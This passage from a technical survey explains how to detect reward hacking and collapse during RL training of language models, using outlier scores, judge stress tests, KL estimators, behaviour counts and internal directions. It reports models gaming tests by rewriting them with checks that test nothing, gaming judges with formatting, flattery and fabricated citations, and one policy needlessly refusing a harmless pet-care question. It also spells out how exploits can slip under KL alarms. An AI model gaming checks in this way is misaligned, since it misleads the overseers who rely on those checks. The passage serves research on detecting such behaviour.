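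The outlier score, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability or MOP, compares the policy's answers with those of the reference policy:

1. Pass answers from both models through InfoRM, and compute the mean and covariance of the reference policy's vectors.
2. For each new answer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which measures each direction in units of its normal variation and allows for correlations.
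3. Convert the distance into a *p*-value with a chi-squared distribution, on the assumption that the reference vectors are roughly normal.
4. Report the share of answers with a *p*-value below 0.01.

Suppose a latent space has only two directions, which are uncorrelated, and reference answers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along them. An answer displaced from the centre by 1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1² + 5² = 26, well above the 1% cut-off of 9.2. An answer displaced by 2 and 0.1 has a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5, which is below the cut-off, even though its Euclidean distance from the centre is larger.

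If the assumptions held exactly, an unchanged model would have a MOP of 1%, which is two or three answers in a batch of 256. The real figure may well be higher, because Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference answers before fitting, which makes normal variation look smaller than it is. A developer should measure MOP on fresh answers from the reference policy and use the result as the baseline.

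Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen sets of prompts, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently the outliers. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 checked for repetition, excessive caution and straying off topic. Some cases are blatant, such as a policy that was asked about keeping a chinchilla, refused on ethical grounds and recommended mental health support. The evidence consists of plots, with no recall or false positive rate. It also gives little indication of whether the method would catch subtler hacks, such as a plausible invented fact, which might lie close to normal answers in the latent space. A policy that learned a new and better way of answering could also appear as an outlier.

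The pattern appeared only in InfoRM's latent space. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. A developer who wants to use MOP must therefore train an InfoRM model, though the policy can optimise a different reward. It is probably wise to keep the model used for monitoring separate from the reward being optimised. Miao and colleagues also propose penalising the Mahalanobis distance during training, and report that this keeps MOP low. But the penalty would lower MOP whether or not it made the answers better, so MOP is much weaker evidence in those runs.

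In the early-stopping experiment, the researchers trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those from before training, on prompts from AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Stopping on MOP gave a substantially higher win rate than letting the run finish, and also beat a full run with a KL penalty. The win rates appear only in a chart, and the description omits the MOP value that triggered the stop.

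How impressive it is to beat the KL penalty depends on how well the penalty worked. Other results for Llama2-7B give a rough idea, since they pit a policy trained on InfoRM's reward against both of the full runs. Its win rates, with ties counted as half a win, were:

| Prompts | Against the ordinary reward model | Against the same with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 72% | 77% |
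| AlpacaFarm | 70% | 63% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 78% | 53% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 79% | 58% |

A higher figure means a weaker opponent. On Anthropic-Helpful, the KL penalty seems to have done more harm than good, so it is easy to beat there. The penalty helped most on the two sets of safety-related prompts, which the early-stopping experiment left out. The ordinary run also deteriorated late in training, so almost any earlier stop would have improved on it. The experiment includes no run that stopped at a step fixed in advance.

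Llama2-7B and the version of GPT-4 that labelled the hacking and judged AlpacaFarm date from 2023. No human ratings or hidden tests confirm that the early-stopped policy was better. An earlier version of the method, *InfoRM* (2024), already included an automatic stopping rule. It used a different score, based on how far clusters of the policy's answers had moved from the nearest reference answers.

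### Stress-testing the judge

A policy can learn to exploit a judge model too. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, found that people classed 18 to 21% of answers as gaming a GPT-4 judge, depending on the task. Their test rewrites an answer in ways that should not affect its quality and checks whether the judge's score changes anyway:

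1. Make five versions with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The length must stay within 5%.
2. Make five more versions that paraphrase or condense the content but keep the formatting.
3. Discard any version whose meaning has changed, according to a text-similarity score and a model that checks whether each text implies the other.
4. Have the judge score the original and the remaining versions, and average the fall in score for each kind of change.

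The test statistic is

*G* = format fall / (format fall + content fall)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator. An answer counts as gamed if *G* exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.6. In one of their examples, a clear summary lost 0.08 points when its formatting changed and 0.15 when its content did. *G* is 0.08/0.23, or 0.35, and the summary passes.

*G* can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for it when changing the content raises the score. In a second example, a repetitive answer full of bullet points lost 0.31 when its formatting changed but gained 0.12 when its content did, so *G* is 0.31/0.19, or 1.63. The rule still flags that answer. But if rewording had raised the score by 0.40, *G* would have been about −3.4, and the rule would have missed a blatant case. Plotting the two changes separately would avoid this problem. The content test is also questionable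 because the reworded versions must also pass the meaning check. A judge that scores only substance should give a faithful paraphrase almost the same score, which makes the denominator small and the ratio noisy.

In the language-model experiments, the stress test ran alongside two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The trials covered all 32 combinations of four tasks, two sizes of Llama 3, two training methods and two judges. One of the training methods, direct preference optimisation, learns from ranked pairs of answers rather than by reinforcement learning.

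On 1,200 examples labelled by people, the combined system had a precision of 71.7% (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 75.2% (the share of gamed examples it flagged). The headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% match only one of the 32 combinations, summarisation by the smaller model with direct preference optimisation and a GPT-4 judge. About 17% of the examples were gamed, so the overall rates imply that the system caught roughly 154 cases, missed 51 and raised 61 false alarms. Early in a run, when perhaps 1% of answers are gamed, about one in nine of the same system's flags would be right.

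Akter and colleagues report that the check takes 2.1% of training time and about 0.8 seconds per answer. Each answer needs up to eleven scores from the judge instead of one, which could be expensive with a commercial model. People also have to label 100 examples at the start and spend about 25 minutes on spot checks over a run with ten checkpoints.

The stress test misses exploits that don't depend on formatting. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples of each of three such exploits and measured recall:

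| Type of gaming | Stress test alone | Correlation tracker alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident invention | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Fabricated citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the protection against invention and flattery therefore comes from comparing the judge's scores with people's, which is another form of held-out score. In the summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ones fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. Tracking that correlation seems to require new human labels, although Akter and colleagues describe the system as needing none after calibration. Their study of games and simulated robots, with a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, has a similar dependence, because two of its six detectors compare the proxy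 directly with the true objective. The researchers could compute that objective because they had defined it.

The claimed warning time is a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the comparison model's answers. In the summarisation runs, the alarms came at checkpoint 4 with the GPT-4 judge and checkpoint 3 with the Llama judge. But under the published protocol, the first five checkpoints are for calibration and can't trigger an alarm. A developer who followed it would have received no alarm before checkpoint 6, losing most or all of the warning time.

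## Measuring how far behaviour has moved from a reference

Unlike checking the reward, comparing the policy with the frozen reference policy doesn't require a second judgement of quality from people, hidden tests or another model. The software takes text that the policy has just written, compares how likely each policy was to write it, and uses the difference to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. Someone still has to work out whether the change is harmful.

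### Estimating KL divergence

For one prompt, the KL divergence is

KL = average of log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] over answers *y* written by the policy

where π(*y*) is the policy's probability of writing *y* and π_ref(*y*) is the reference policy's. It is zero when the two models agree and can't be negative. Because the average covers only what the policy writes now, it gives little weight to behaviour that has disappeared. Suppose the reference policy refused half of a set of dangerous requests, and the current policy refuses none but otherwise answers as before. The KL divergence on those requests is only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

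The exact value requires a sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. With *r* = π_ref(*y*) / π(*y*), they are

k1 = −log *r*

k2 = ½ (log *r*)²

k3 = *r* − 1 − log *r*

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one that overwrites the tests and one that solves the problem. The reference policy overwrites the tests with probability 0.1, and the current policy with probability 0.5. The exact KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or 0.511 nats. The estimators give:

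| Sampled answer | *r* | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Solves the problem | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, since their averages match the exact value, while k2 is 44% too high. But k1 varies much more from sample to sample. If one of four sampled answers overwrites the tests, the k1 estimate is −0.04, which is impossible for a KL divergence. In this example, 5 out of 16 batches of four would give a negative estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the same problem and proposes a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, a type that replaces some of the random sampling with exact averaging.

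The noise matters most early in a run, when the policy has barely moved. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions and a true KL divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, and that of k3 was 1.42 times. With 256 independent samples, the standard error would be 125% of the true value for k1 and 9% for k3. At a true value of 0.5, the standard deviations of k1 and k3 were similar (2 and 1.7 times the true value). At that divergence, k2 had a bias of 25%.

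Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2, and it is a good default while the two models are close, but it can mislead after a large change. Suppose the reference policy gave a token a probability of 1% and the policy now gives it 99.99%. The exact KL divergence for that token is 4.60 nats. k1 gives 4.61 on almost every sample. k3 gives 3.62 on almost every sample and about 9,890 on one in ten thousand, so its plot is usually about one nat too low, with an occasional huge spike when nothing has changed. Logging both k1 and k3 adds almost no overhead.

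An auditor should also check whether a plotted KL value is per token or per answer. Software usually computes KL token by token, and some dashboards show the mean over tokens while others show the sum over the answer. For a 500-token answer, a mean of 0.02 nats per token is a total of 10 nats. The over-optimisation curve uses distances for whole answers. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens that the scored policy itself sampled. If the rollouts come from a slightly older copy of the policy, the result is still positive but no longer estimates the KL divergence.

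An accurate KL plot doesn't guarantee that a KL penalty is working. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that an unbiased KL estimate can give a biased gradient, depending on where it is used in training. When k1 is put in the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without consistently pulling the model towards the reference. In the paper's mathematics runs, this made Qwen2.5-7B unstable at two of four penalty strengths and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three of four. Subtracting k1 from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, gave a biased gradient but stable training.

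### What the mean KL can miss

Suppose the policy exploits the scoring on 2% of prompts and is otherwise unchanged. If each exploit is 10 nats from the reference, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference to write it. The mean KL divergence across all prompts is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 nats.

The signal would also be intermittent. With 16 prompts per step, about 72% of steps would contain no affected prompt. A step with one affected prompt would have a mean of 0.625 nats if all 16 of that prompt's rollouts used the exploit, and the mean would probably return to zero on the next step.

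Now suppose the policy starts opening every answer with a polite phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand answers. That adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL on every prompt. This harmless change raises the mean about 35 times as much as the exploit does, so an alarm on mean KL would go off for the phrase but not for the exploit.

How far an exploit can spread within a given KL budget depends on how common it was at the start. If its rate on a prompt rises from *p* to *q*, the KL divergence must be at least

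*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If an exploit starts in 0.1% of rollouts, the KL divergence from the reference must reach at least 0.37 nats for the exploit to spread to 10% of rollouts, 2.8 nats for half and 6.9 nats for all. An alarm set at 5 nats could therefore fail to trigger while half of all rollouts use the exploit. An exploit that starts in 10% of rollouts can spread to all of them with a divergence of only 2.3 nats.

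It helps to compute the mean separately for each group of prompts, such as each task type, difficulty level or data source. If all the exploited prompts belong to a group that makes up 5% of the data, that group's mean is 4 nats while the others stay near zero. It also helps to plot an upper percentile next to the median. In the example, the exploit raises the 99th percentile to 10 nats and leaves the median at zero, whereas the polite phrase raises both by 6.9 nats. The percentile must be high enough to catch rare exploits, since the 95th would miss one on 2% of prompts. The top 1% of a 256-rollout step is only two or three rollouts, so it is better to compute the percentile on a large fixed set of prompts or over several steps combined.

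These breakdowns are mainly useful for choosing which rollouts to read. Long answers accumulate more KL, so the top percentile may just contain the longest ones, and an exploit that has spread to every prompt moves the median as well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives a rule of thumb that very large values usually mean a bug or a broken model. Some training software also rejects updates that exceed a KL limit, a safeguard that belongs with freezing and rollback.

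### Comparison with a trusted policy

The idea of detecting reward hacking by comparing a policy with a trusted one goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained policies of different sizes in simulators and found that larger ones sometimes switched abruptly to a strategy with a higher proxy reward and a much lower true reward. In one traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, small policies merged their cars onto the highway, but large ones stopped them on the on-ramp so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Extrapolating from the smaller policies would not have predicted this change.

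Their benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable results and asks a detector to sort other policies into acceptable and problematic. The baseline detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in the traffic simulator or 32 times in a simulator of COVID restrictions.
2. At regular intervals, take the state that it has reached and compute the action probabilities of both policies there, *P* and *Q*.
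3. Compute a distance between *P* and *Q*.
4. Use the mean or the range of these distances as the anomaly score.

With *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, the two distances are

Jensen-Shannon = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

Hellinger = ½ Σ (√*P* − √*Q*)²

In the two-answer example, they come to 0.10 and 0.11. Unlike KL divergence, they have maximum values (log 2 and 1), so one extreme moment can't dominate the mean.

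Pan and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
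| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector works well on every task. In the COVID task, the mean distances do about as well as guessing while the range does well, perhaps because the problematic policies differ sharply at a few moments and little otherwise. The samples are also very small. The first task has only 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, so a single pair can change a detector's score by almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the first task, all three detectors score 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

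The benchmark compares finished policies of different sizes, not successive checkpoints of one run. It therefore tests whether a distance can separate good policies from bad ones, but not how early in a run that distance could be used to detect a problem.

### Comparing visited states

Those detectors compare the two policies' actions in whatever states the unknown policy reaches, without measuring how unusual the states are. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this is the wrong comparison for long tasks, and the same objection applies to ordinary KL. In one of their tasks, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each decision, the trained policy is only a little more likely than the original to give slightly less insulin. Over time, these small differences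 take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

One proposed method compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state, or each combination of state and action, giving less weight to later steps. Proofs show that almost no penalty on action differences alone can guarantee a minimum true reward, whereas a penalty on occupancy differences can.

Averaging over decisions causes part of the problem. Suppose the policies differ by 0.01 nats at each decision, and the policy makes a decision every five minutes. Over a day-long episode of 288 decisions, that adds up to 2.9 nats. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, this sum is the KL divergence between whole episodes, and it limits how far the distribution of visited states can have moved. For a long task, the total per episode is therefore safer to plot than the mean per action, though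 it doesn't show which states have become more common.

Laidlaw and colleagues used each kind of divergence as a training penalty. In the glucose task, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the original policy and −599.0 after training with no penalty. The best KL penalty on actions brought it back only to −73.4. The best penalty on states and actions together reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, however, a penalty on states alone did worse than one on actions (−2.18 against −1.29, with the same type of divergence). The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, and a developer doesn't have the true reward.

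The best glucose result used the χ² divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1, instead of KL. χ² gives far more weight to extreme departures from the reference. The exploit on 2% of prompts contributes about 440 and the polite phrase 999, so the phrase counts for about twice as much as the exploit, compared with 35 times as much under KL. However, a handful of samples can determine the whole χ² estimate.

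Comparing states adds nothing for a chatbot that answers once, because its only state is the prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two approaches to give different results for models that hold long conversations or use tools. They estimated occupancy by training a classifier to distinguish the states each policy visits. An auditor could use such a classifier as a monitor alone, though the experiments tested it only as part of a penalty. For a coding agent, a much simpler check is to measure how often episodes end with the test files changed.

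### Counting behaviours directly

Simple counts on the fixed prompt set can show drift that people would recognise, such as changes in answer length, refusals, failed tool calls and style markers like headings, emojis or praise for the user. Refusals of harmless and dangerous requests need separate rates, because the total can stay level while the first rises and the second falls. Tool errors should be a share of tool calls, and the number of calls needs its own plot, because a policy that stops using a tool makes no errors with it.

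Detecting small changes requires large samples. A rise in refusals from 2% to 4% is about 2.6 standard errors with 1,000 independent prompts at each checkpoint, but only 1.2 with 200. Wang and colleagues consider checks on length or formatting useful for known weaknesses, but unsustainable as a general defence because each new exploit needs another check. The GPT-4o sycophancy update and Cursor's edit rate both involve counts of this kind.

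A count can warn before the reward does. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems with the same scoring as Wong and colleagues. They gave the models write access to run_tests() without prompting them to use it. Training went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but still failed. The new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass.
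2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that checked nothing. These passed, and the behaviour took over.

The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had write access and solved 1.2% when it did not.

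A program that counted every rewritten run_tests(), successful or not, would have raised the alarm about 25 steps before the exploit began to earn reward. Two other plausible alarm rules would have failed. A comparison with the reference policy would have shown little change in the first phase, because the model was already rewriting the tests in many rollouts at the first step. A rule that required a sustained rise would not have triggered, because the count fell instead, and someone watching the second phase might have concluded that the problem had gone away. The absolute count on the starting model was the best warning, and it was available before training.

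Whether the exploit returned depended on how much honest reward was available. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never reached the third phase, although Llama still did. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, lower limits shortened the second phase. A drop in attempted exploits is therefore more reassuring if the honest success rate is also rising. This sequence may be less common with other exploits. The models made frequent, clumsy attempts at first, but an exploit that works the first time gives no such warning.

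### Persona vectors and other internal directions

Counting works only for behaviour that someone has thought to count. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, aim at broader traits, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to build one from a written description of the trait:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others.
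2. Average the internal activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space.
3. During training, project new activations onto that direction and track the change.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies this procedure to seven traits at every checkpoint. It uses the starting model's directions throughout and divides each change by the size of that model's average activation, because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about 80 between models.

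Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples supplied by someone else. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts findings that persona vectors can predict and control the personality shifts that follow fine-tuning on a narrow task. The procedure can also be used in reinforcement learning, since it needs only the starting model and the activations of later checkpoints. The alarm level may not transfer, however, and even the direction of the change is uncertain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code. The activations moved along the misalignment direction when they trained a small add-on to the weights, but the alignment with that direction changed sign when they trained all the weights on the same data. An alarm calibrated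 on the first method could therefore miss the change produced by the second.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) provides a little evidence from online training. Models trained with online reinforcement learning changed how they gave advice but stayed within about ±0.3 on all seven traits, while models trained by imitation shifted much more. The measurements came from feeding each model's replies to the original model, so they reflect the text and could miss a change inside the trained model. The experiment did not test for reward hacking, so it also provides little evidence about recall.

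Wu and Tang built an internal "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about non-coding topics, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and tested it during actual hacking. Its score rose with the hacking rate in runs with write access and stayed flat in runs without it. It separated hacking from other rollouts with an AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 51% to 57% for directions representing wordiness, formality and code style. Directions extracted again after training were almost identical to the originals (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), so the original direction did not become outdated during these runs.

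This is good evidence that the score can identify hacking as it happens, at least in this set-up. Wu and Tang did not measure whether the score rises before the hacking rate does. If the two rise together, the score gives no earlier warning than counting rewritten tests. The score would be more useful for an exploit that no program can recognise. There is better evidence of early warning for the questions that Beigi and colleagues put to their checkpoints, since they measured a lead of about 40 steps.

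### The direction of weight updates

Clean and hacking runs also differ in their weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, subtracted the starting weights from those at steps 20 and 80. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by size, to find the largest direction of change in each weight matrix. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions at the two steps, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

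In a clean run of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers. In a run with a loophole in the prompt, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The gap remained in a comparison of the five largest directions.

However, the failure had already happened by the second measurement, at step 80. The proxy reward in the ordinary run with the loophole levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the exploit had probably taken over about 30 steps before that measurement. An earlier comparison, such as step 20 with step 30, might give some warning, but the published measurements don't include one.

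The measure also reacts slowly because it uses the total change since the start. Suppose the weights move in one direction for 20 steps and then at the same speed in a completely unrelated one. The old direction remains the largest until step 40, when the similarity drops from 1 to 0. Comparing the changes over the last 10 steps with those over the 10 before would remove most of this delay but add noise. A developer would also need to measure how much the direction turns in healthy runs, for example when the policy moves on to a new kind of problem. Deng, Huang and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and for this comparison they report no spread across seeds that could be used to set an alarm threshold.

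## Spotting variance spikes and numerical collapse

Numerical collapse usually shows up in the numbers that training software already computes at every step as part of the update. Checking them doesn't require the saved checkpoints and separate calculation needed to compare the directions of weight changes. But these numbers measure the optimisation rather than the policy's behaviour, so they can all look normal while the policy exploits the reward without destabilising training.

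### Entropy and gradient norm

For one token, the policy's entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

summed over every token that it could have written. If one option has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. At 99.9% and 0.1% it is 0.008. Dashboards normally plot the average over all tokens in a batch.

In a healthy run, average entropy tends to fall slowly and level off as the policy assigns more probability to responses that work. A steady fall towards zero precedes a collapse in which all rollouts on a prompt come out alike. Verma puts the typical fall at 0.4 to below 0.05. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence says that entropy collapsed when the team applied its mathematics training to a late checkpoint of its smallest model. The team responded by alternating mathematics with coding.

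Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, saw entropy collapse in some unstable runs and surge in others, so an entropy alarm needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A fall in entropy can be harmless if it comes from a change of format. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens of reasoning at 0.4 nats each, and the policy learns to add 100 tokens of fixed headings at nearly zero. Average entropy per token roughly halves, although the reasoning is as varied as before.

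The gradient lists a proposed change for every weight, and the *gradient norm* is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. In a healthy run, the norm fluctuates around a slowly changing level. Repeated spikes can precede a breakdown, but a single spike may only mean that the batch contained a few rare successes on hard prompts. Most software also clips the gradient. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1.0, the whole gradient is scaled down until its norm equals the limit. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an earlier model, gives clipping as the reason many spikes did little damage.

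If one strange rollout pushes the gradient norm to 20, clipping it to 1.0 divides the whole gradient by 20, including the contributions of the 255 ordinary rollouts. Clipping also hides the spike if the dashboard plots the norm after clipping, because that curve can never exceed 1.0.

### Importance ratios and reward spread

Training software often makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts, so after the first update the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. A token's *importance ratio* is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once this ratio rises above a limit, typically 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below another, typically 0.8.

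Healthy ratios cluster around 1. If the largest ones keep growing, a few tokens can dominate the update. Verma describes this failure in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. One update can change about 10% of the experts handling a token, and the gradients then become invalid numbers, usually in under 50 steps.

The limits can contribute to entropy collapse, since an upper limit of 1.2 lets a token's probability rise from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Verma therefore recommends an upper limit of about 1.28.

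Making more updates per batch widens the ratios even when nothing is wrong, and changing the clipping method greatly changes the share of clipped tokens. In the runs by Dong and colleagues, clipping each token separately affected 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens. Clipping whole responses affected 9% to 15%, and those runs were more stable. A limit on the clipped share that was set for one method would therefore not work for the other.

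Reward variance matters most within each group. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the batch but zero in every group. The batch figure looks excellent, but the policy has no reward differences within groups to learn from. Within-group variance also falls gradually in healthy runs, so a sudden fall while the policy still fails many prompts is more worrying. Verma distinguishes this loss of variance from entropy collapse by checking whether the outputs in each group have become identical or only their scores have. If only the scores match, different prompts will probably help more than trying to raise entropy.

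### How a small mismatch grows

Developers usually generate rollouts with fast sampling software and compute updates with separate training software. The two run the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Dong and colleagues measure this training-inference mismatch with the ratio

ρ = probability in the training software / probability in the sampling software

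and take its standard deviation over all tokens in a training step. Perfect agreement would give zero.

A healthy mismatch curve is low and flat. In a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the mismatch rose by 2%, from 0.01059 to 0.01081. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it rose by 88% over the same range of steps, from 0.01418 to 0.02664. A harmless change of sampling software or numerical precision can also raise the mismatch, but the increase should appear as a single jump at the time of the change.

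It is odd that a rounding error should grow at all, since the software rounds in the same way throughout. Dong and colleagues, together with Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, supply most of an explanation:

1. The two programs add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078.
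2. These differences reach the token probabilities. In a simulation of the last calculation alone, 16-bit and 32-bit probabilities differed by about 0.5% on average and by up to 1.9%.
3. The update treats the rollouts as if the training software had sampled them. Tokens that the sampling software overrates appear too often and get too much weight.
4. Rare tokens suffer most. Suppose the training software gives a token 1%, while the sampling software gives it 0.5% on half of all occasions and 1.5% on the rest. Three quarters of its appearances come from the occasions when the sampling software overrated it.
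5. When such tokens occur in successful rollouts, the update makes them more likely. This can move the weights towards regions where the two programs disagree more, which increases the error in the next update.
6. Longer responses give the errors more room. Zhang and colleagues proved that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Tripling the length raises that ceiling ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

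Dong and colleagues tested the fifth step by deliberately distorting the update in a run that had been stable. Giving 20% extra weight to tokens with a probability below 10% made the mismatch grow, and larger distortions made it grow faster. Ignoring those tokens had a similar effect, but applying random weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 did not. A consistent bias therefore seems to matter much more than random noise, at least at that size.

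Zhang and colleagues put more emphasis on noise. Their evidence for it is indirect, since the gradient norm rose late in training, when they expected the useful part of the gradient to shrink because the model already fitted its problems. A developer could check for noise by splitting a batch in two and comparing the gradients, which would point in different directions if they were noisy. The paper has better evidence for a feedback loop. Cutting the learning rate tenfold suppressed the mismatch although the rounding was the same, so the size of the mismatch must depend on how training has changed the weights.

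Correcting for the mismatch does not always prevent collapse either. Importance sampling, which EleutherAI used to estimate rare exploits, can also correct the sampling error here by multiplying each contribution by ρ. But a consistent ratio of 1.01 per token compounds to about 21,000 over a 1,000-token response, so practical versions cap or discard extreme values, which reintroduces some bias. Most of the versions Zhang and colleagues tried let training run longer but then collapsed more thoroughly than the uncorrected run. Only a capped correction to individual tokens prevented the collapse.

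### Whether mismatch gives an early warning

These two studies, both from February 2026, seem to disagree about how useful the mismatch is as an alarm:

| | Dong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 4-billion-parameter dense model |
| Run | Stable method with a deliberate distortion | Ordinary run that collapsed |
| Measure | Spread of ρ over single tokens | Gap in log-probability over whole responses |
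| Compared with | Entropy and gradient norm | Validation accuracy |
| Timing | Mismatch visibly abnormal first | Both changed near step 300 |

These results are compatible because they compare the mismatch with different things. The mismatch could rise before entropy and gradient norm do and still give no warning of a fall in accuracy. The models also differ. The mismatch barely grew in the dense model that Dong and colleagues trained, so in a dense model it may stay within its normal range until the run is already failing.

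The token and whole-response measures can also differ for the same rollouts. If the sampling software overstates the probabilities of half the tokens in a response by 1% and understates the rest by 1%, the token measure is about 0.01, but the errors cancel over the whole response. The whole-response measure also tends to grow with length. Length can't explain all of the rise that Zhang and colleagues saw, since their responses lengthened around step 100 and the mismatch appeared around step 300. A developer could log both measures, and a third that covers only the first few hundred tokens so that length doesn't affect it.

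Dong and colleagues call the mismatch the earliest indicator of collapse, but they show this with plots and don't report how many steps before collapse it appears. The clearest plot comes from the distorted run, where the distortion acted on rare tokens. The mismatch was already greatest on those tokens, so its moving first is unsurprising. A run that fails for another reason might not follow the same order.

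In the dense run, response length gave much more warning. The average jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse. An 8-billion-parameter model had a similar jump. Zhang and colleagues used this signal to lower the learning rate automatically. Their method starts halving the rate at 1.8 times the step number of the jump and stops at a tenth of the original rate. Training then remained stable in both models. However, a model learning to reason at greater length can produce the same jump, so the jump is a better reason to watch a run closely than to stop it.

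### Falling likelihood behind a rising reward

Neither response length nor gradient norm would have helped much with the failure described by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine and tracked how probable the policy considered its own correct rollouts. GRPO is supposed to make correct rollouts more likely, but training went through three phases:

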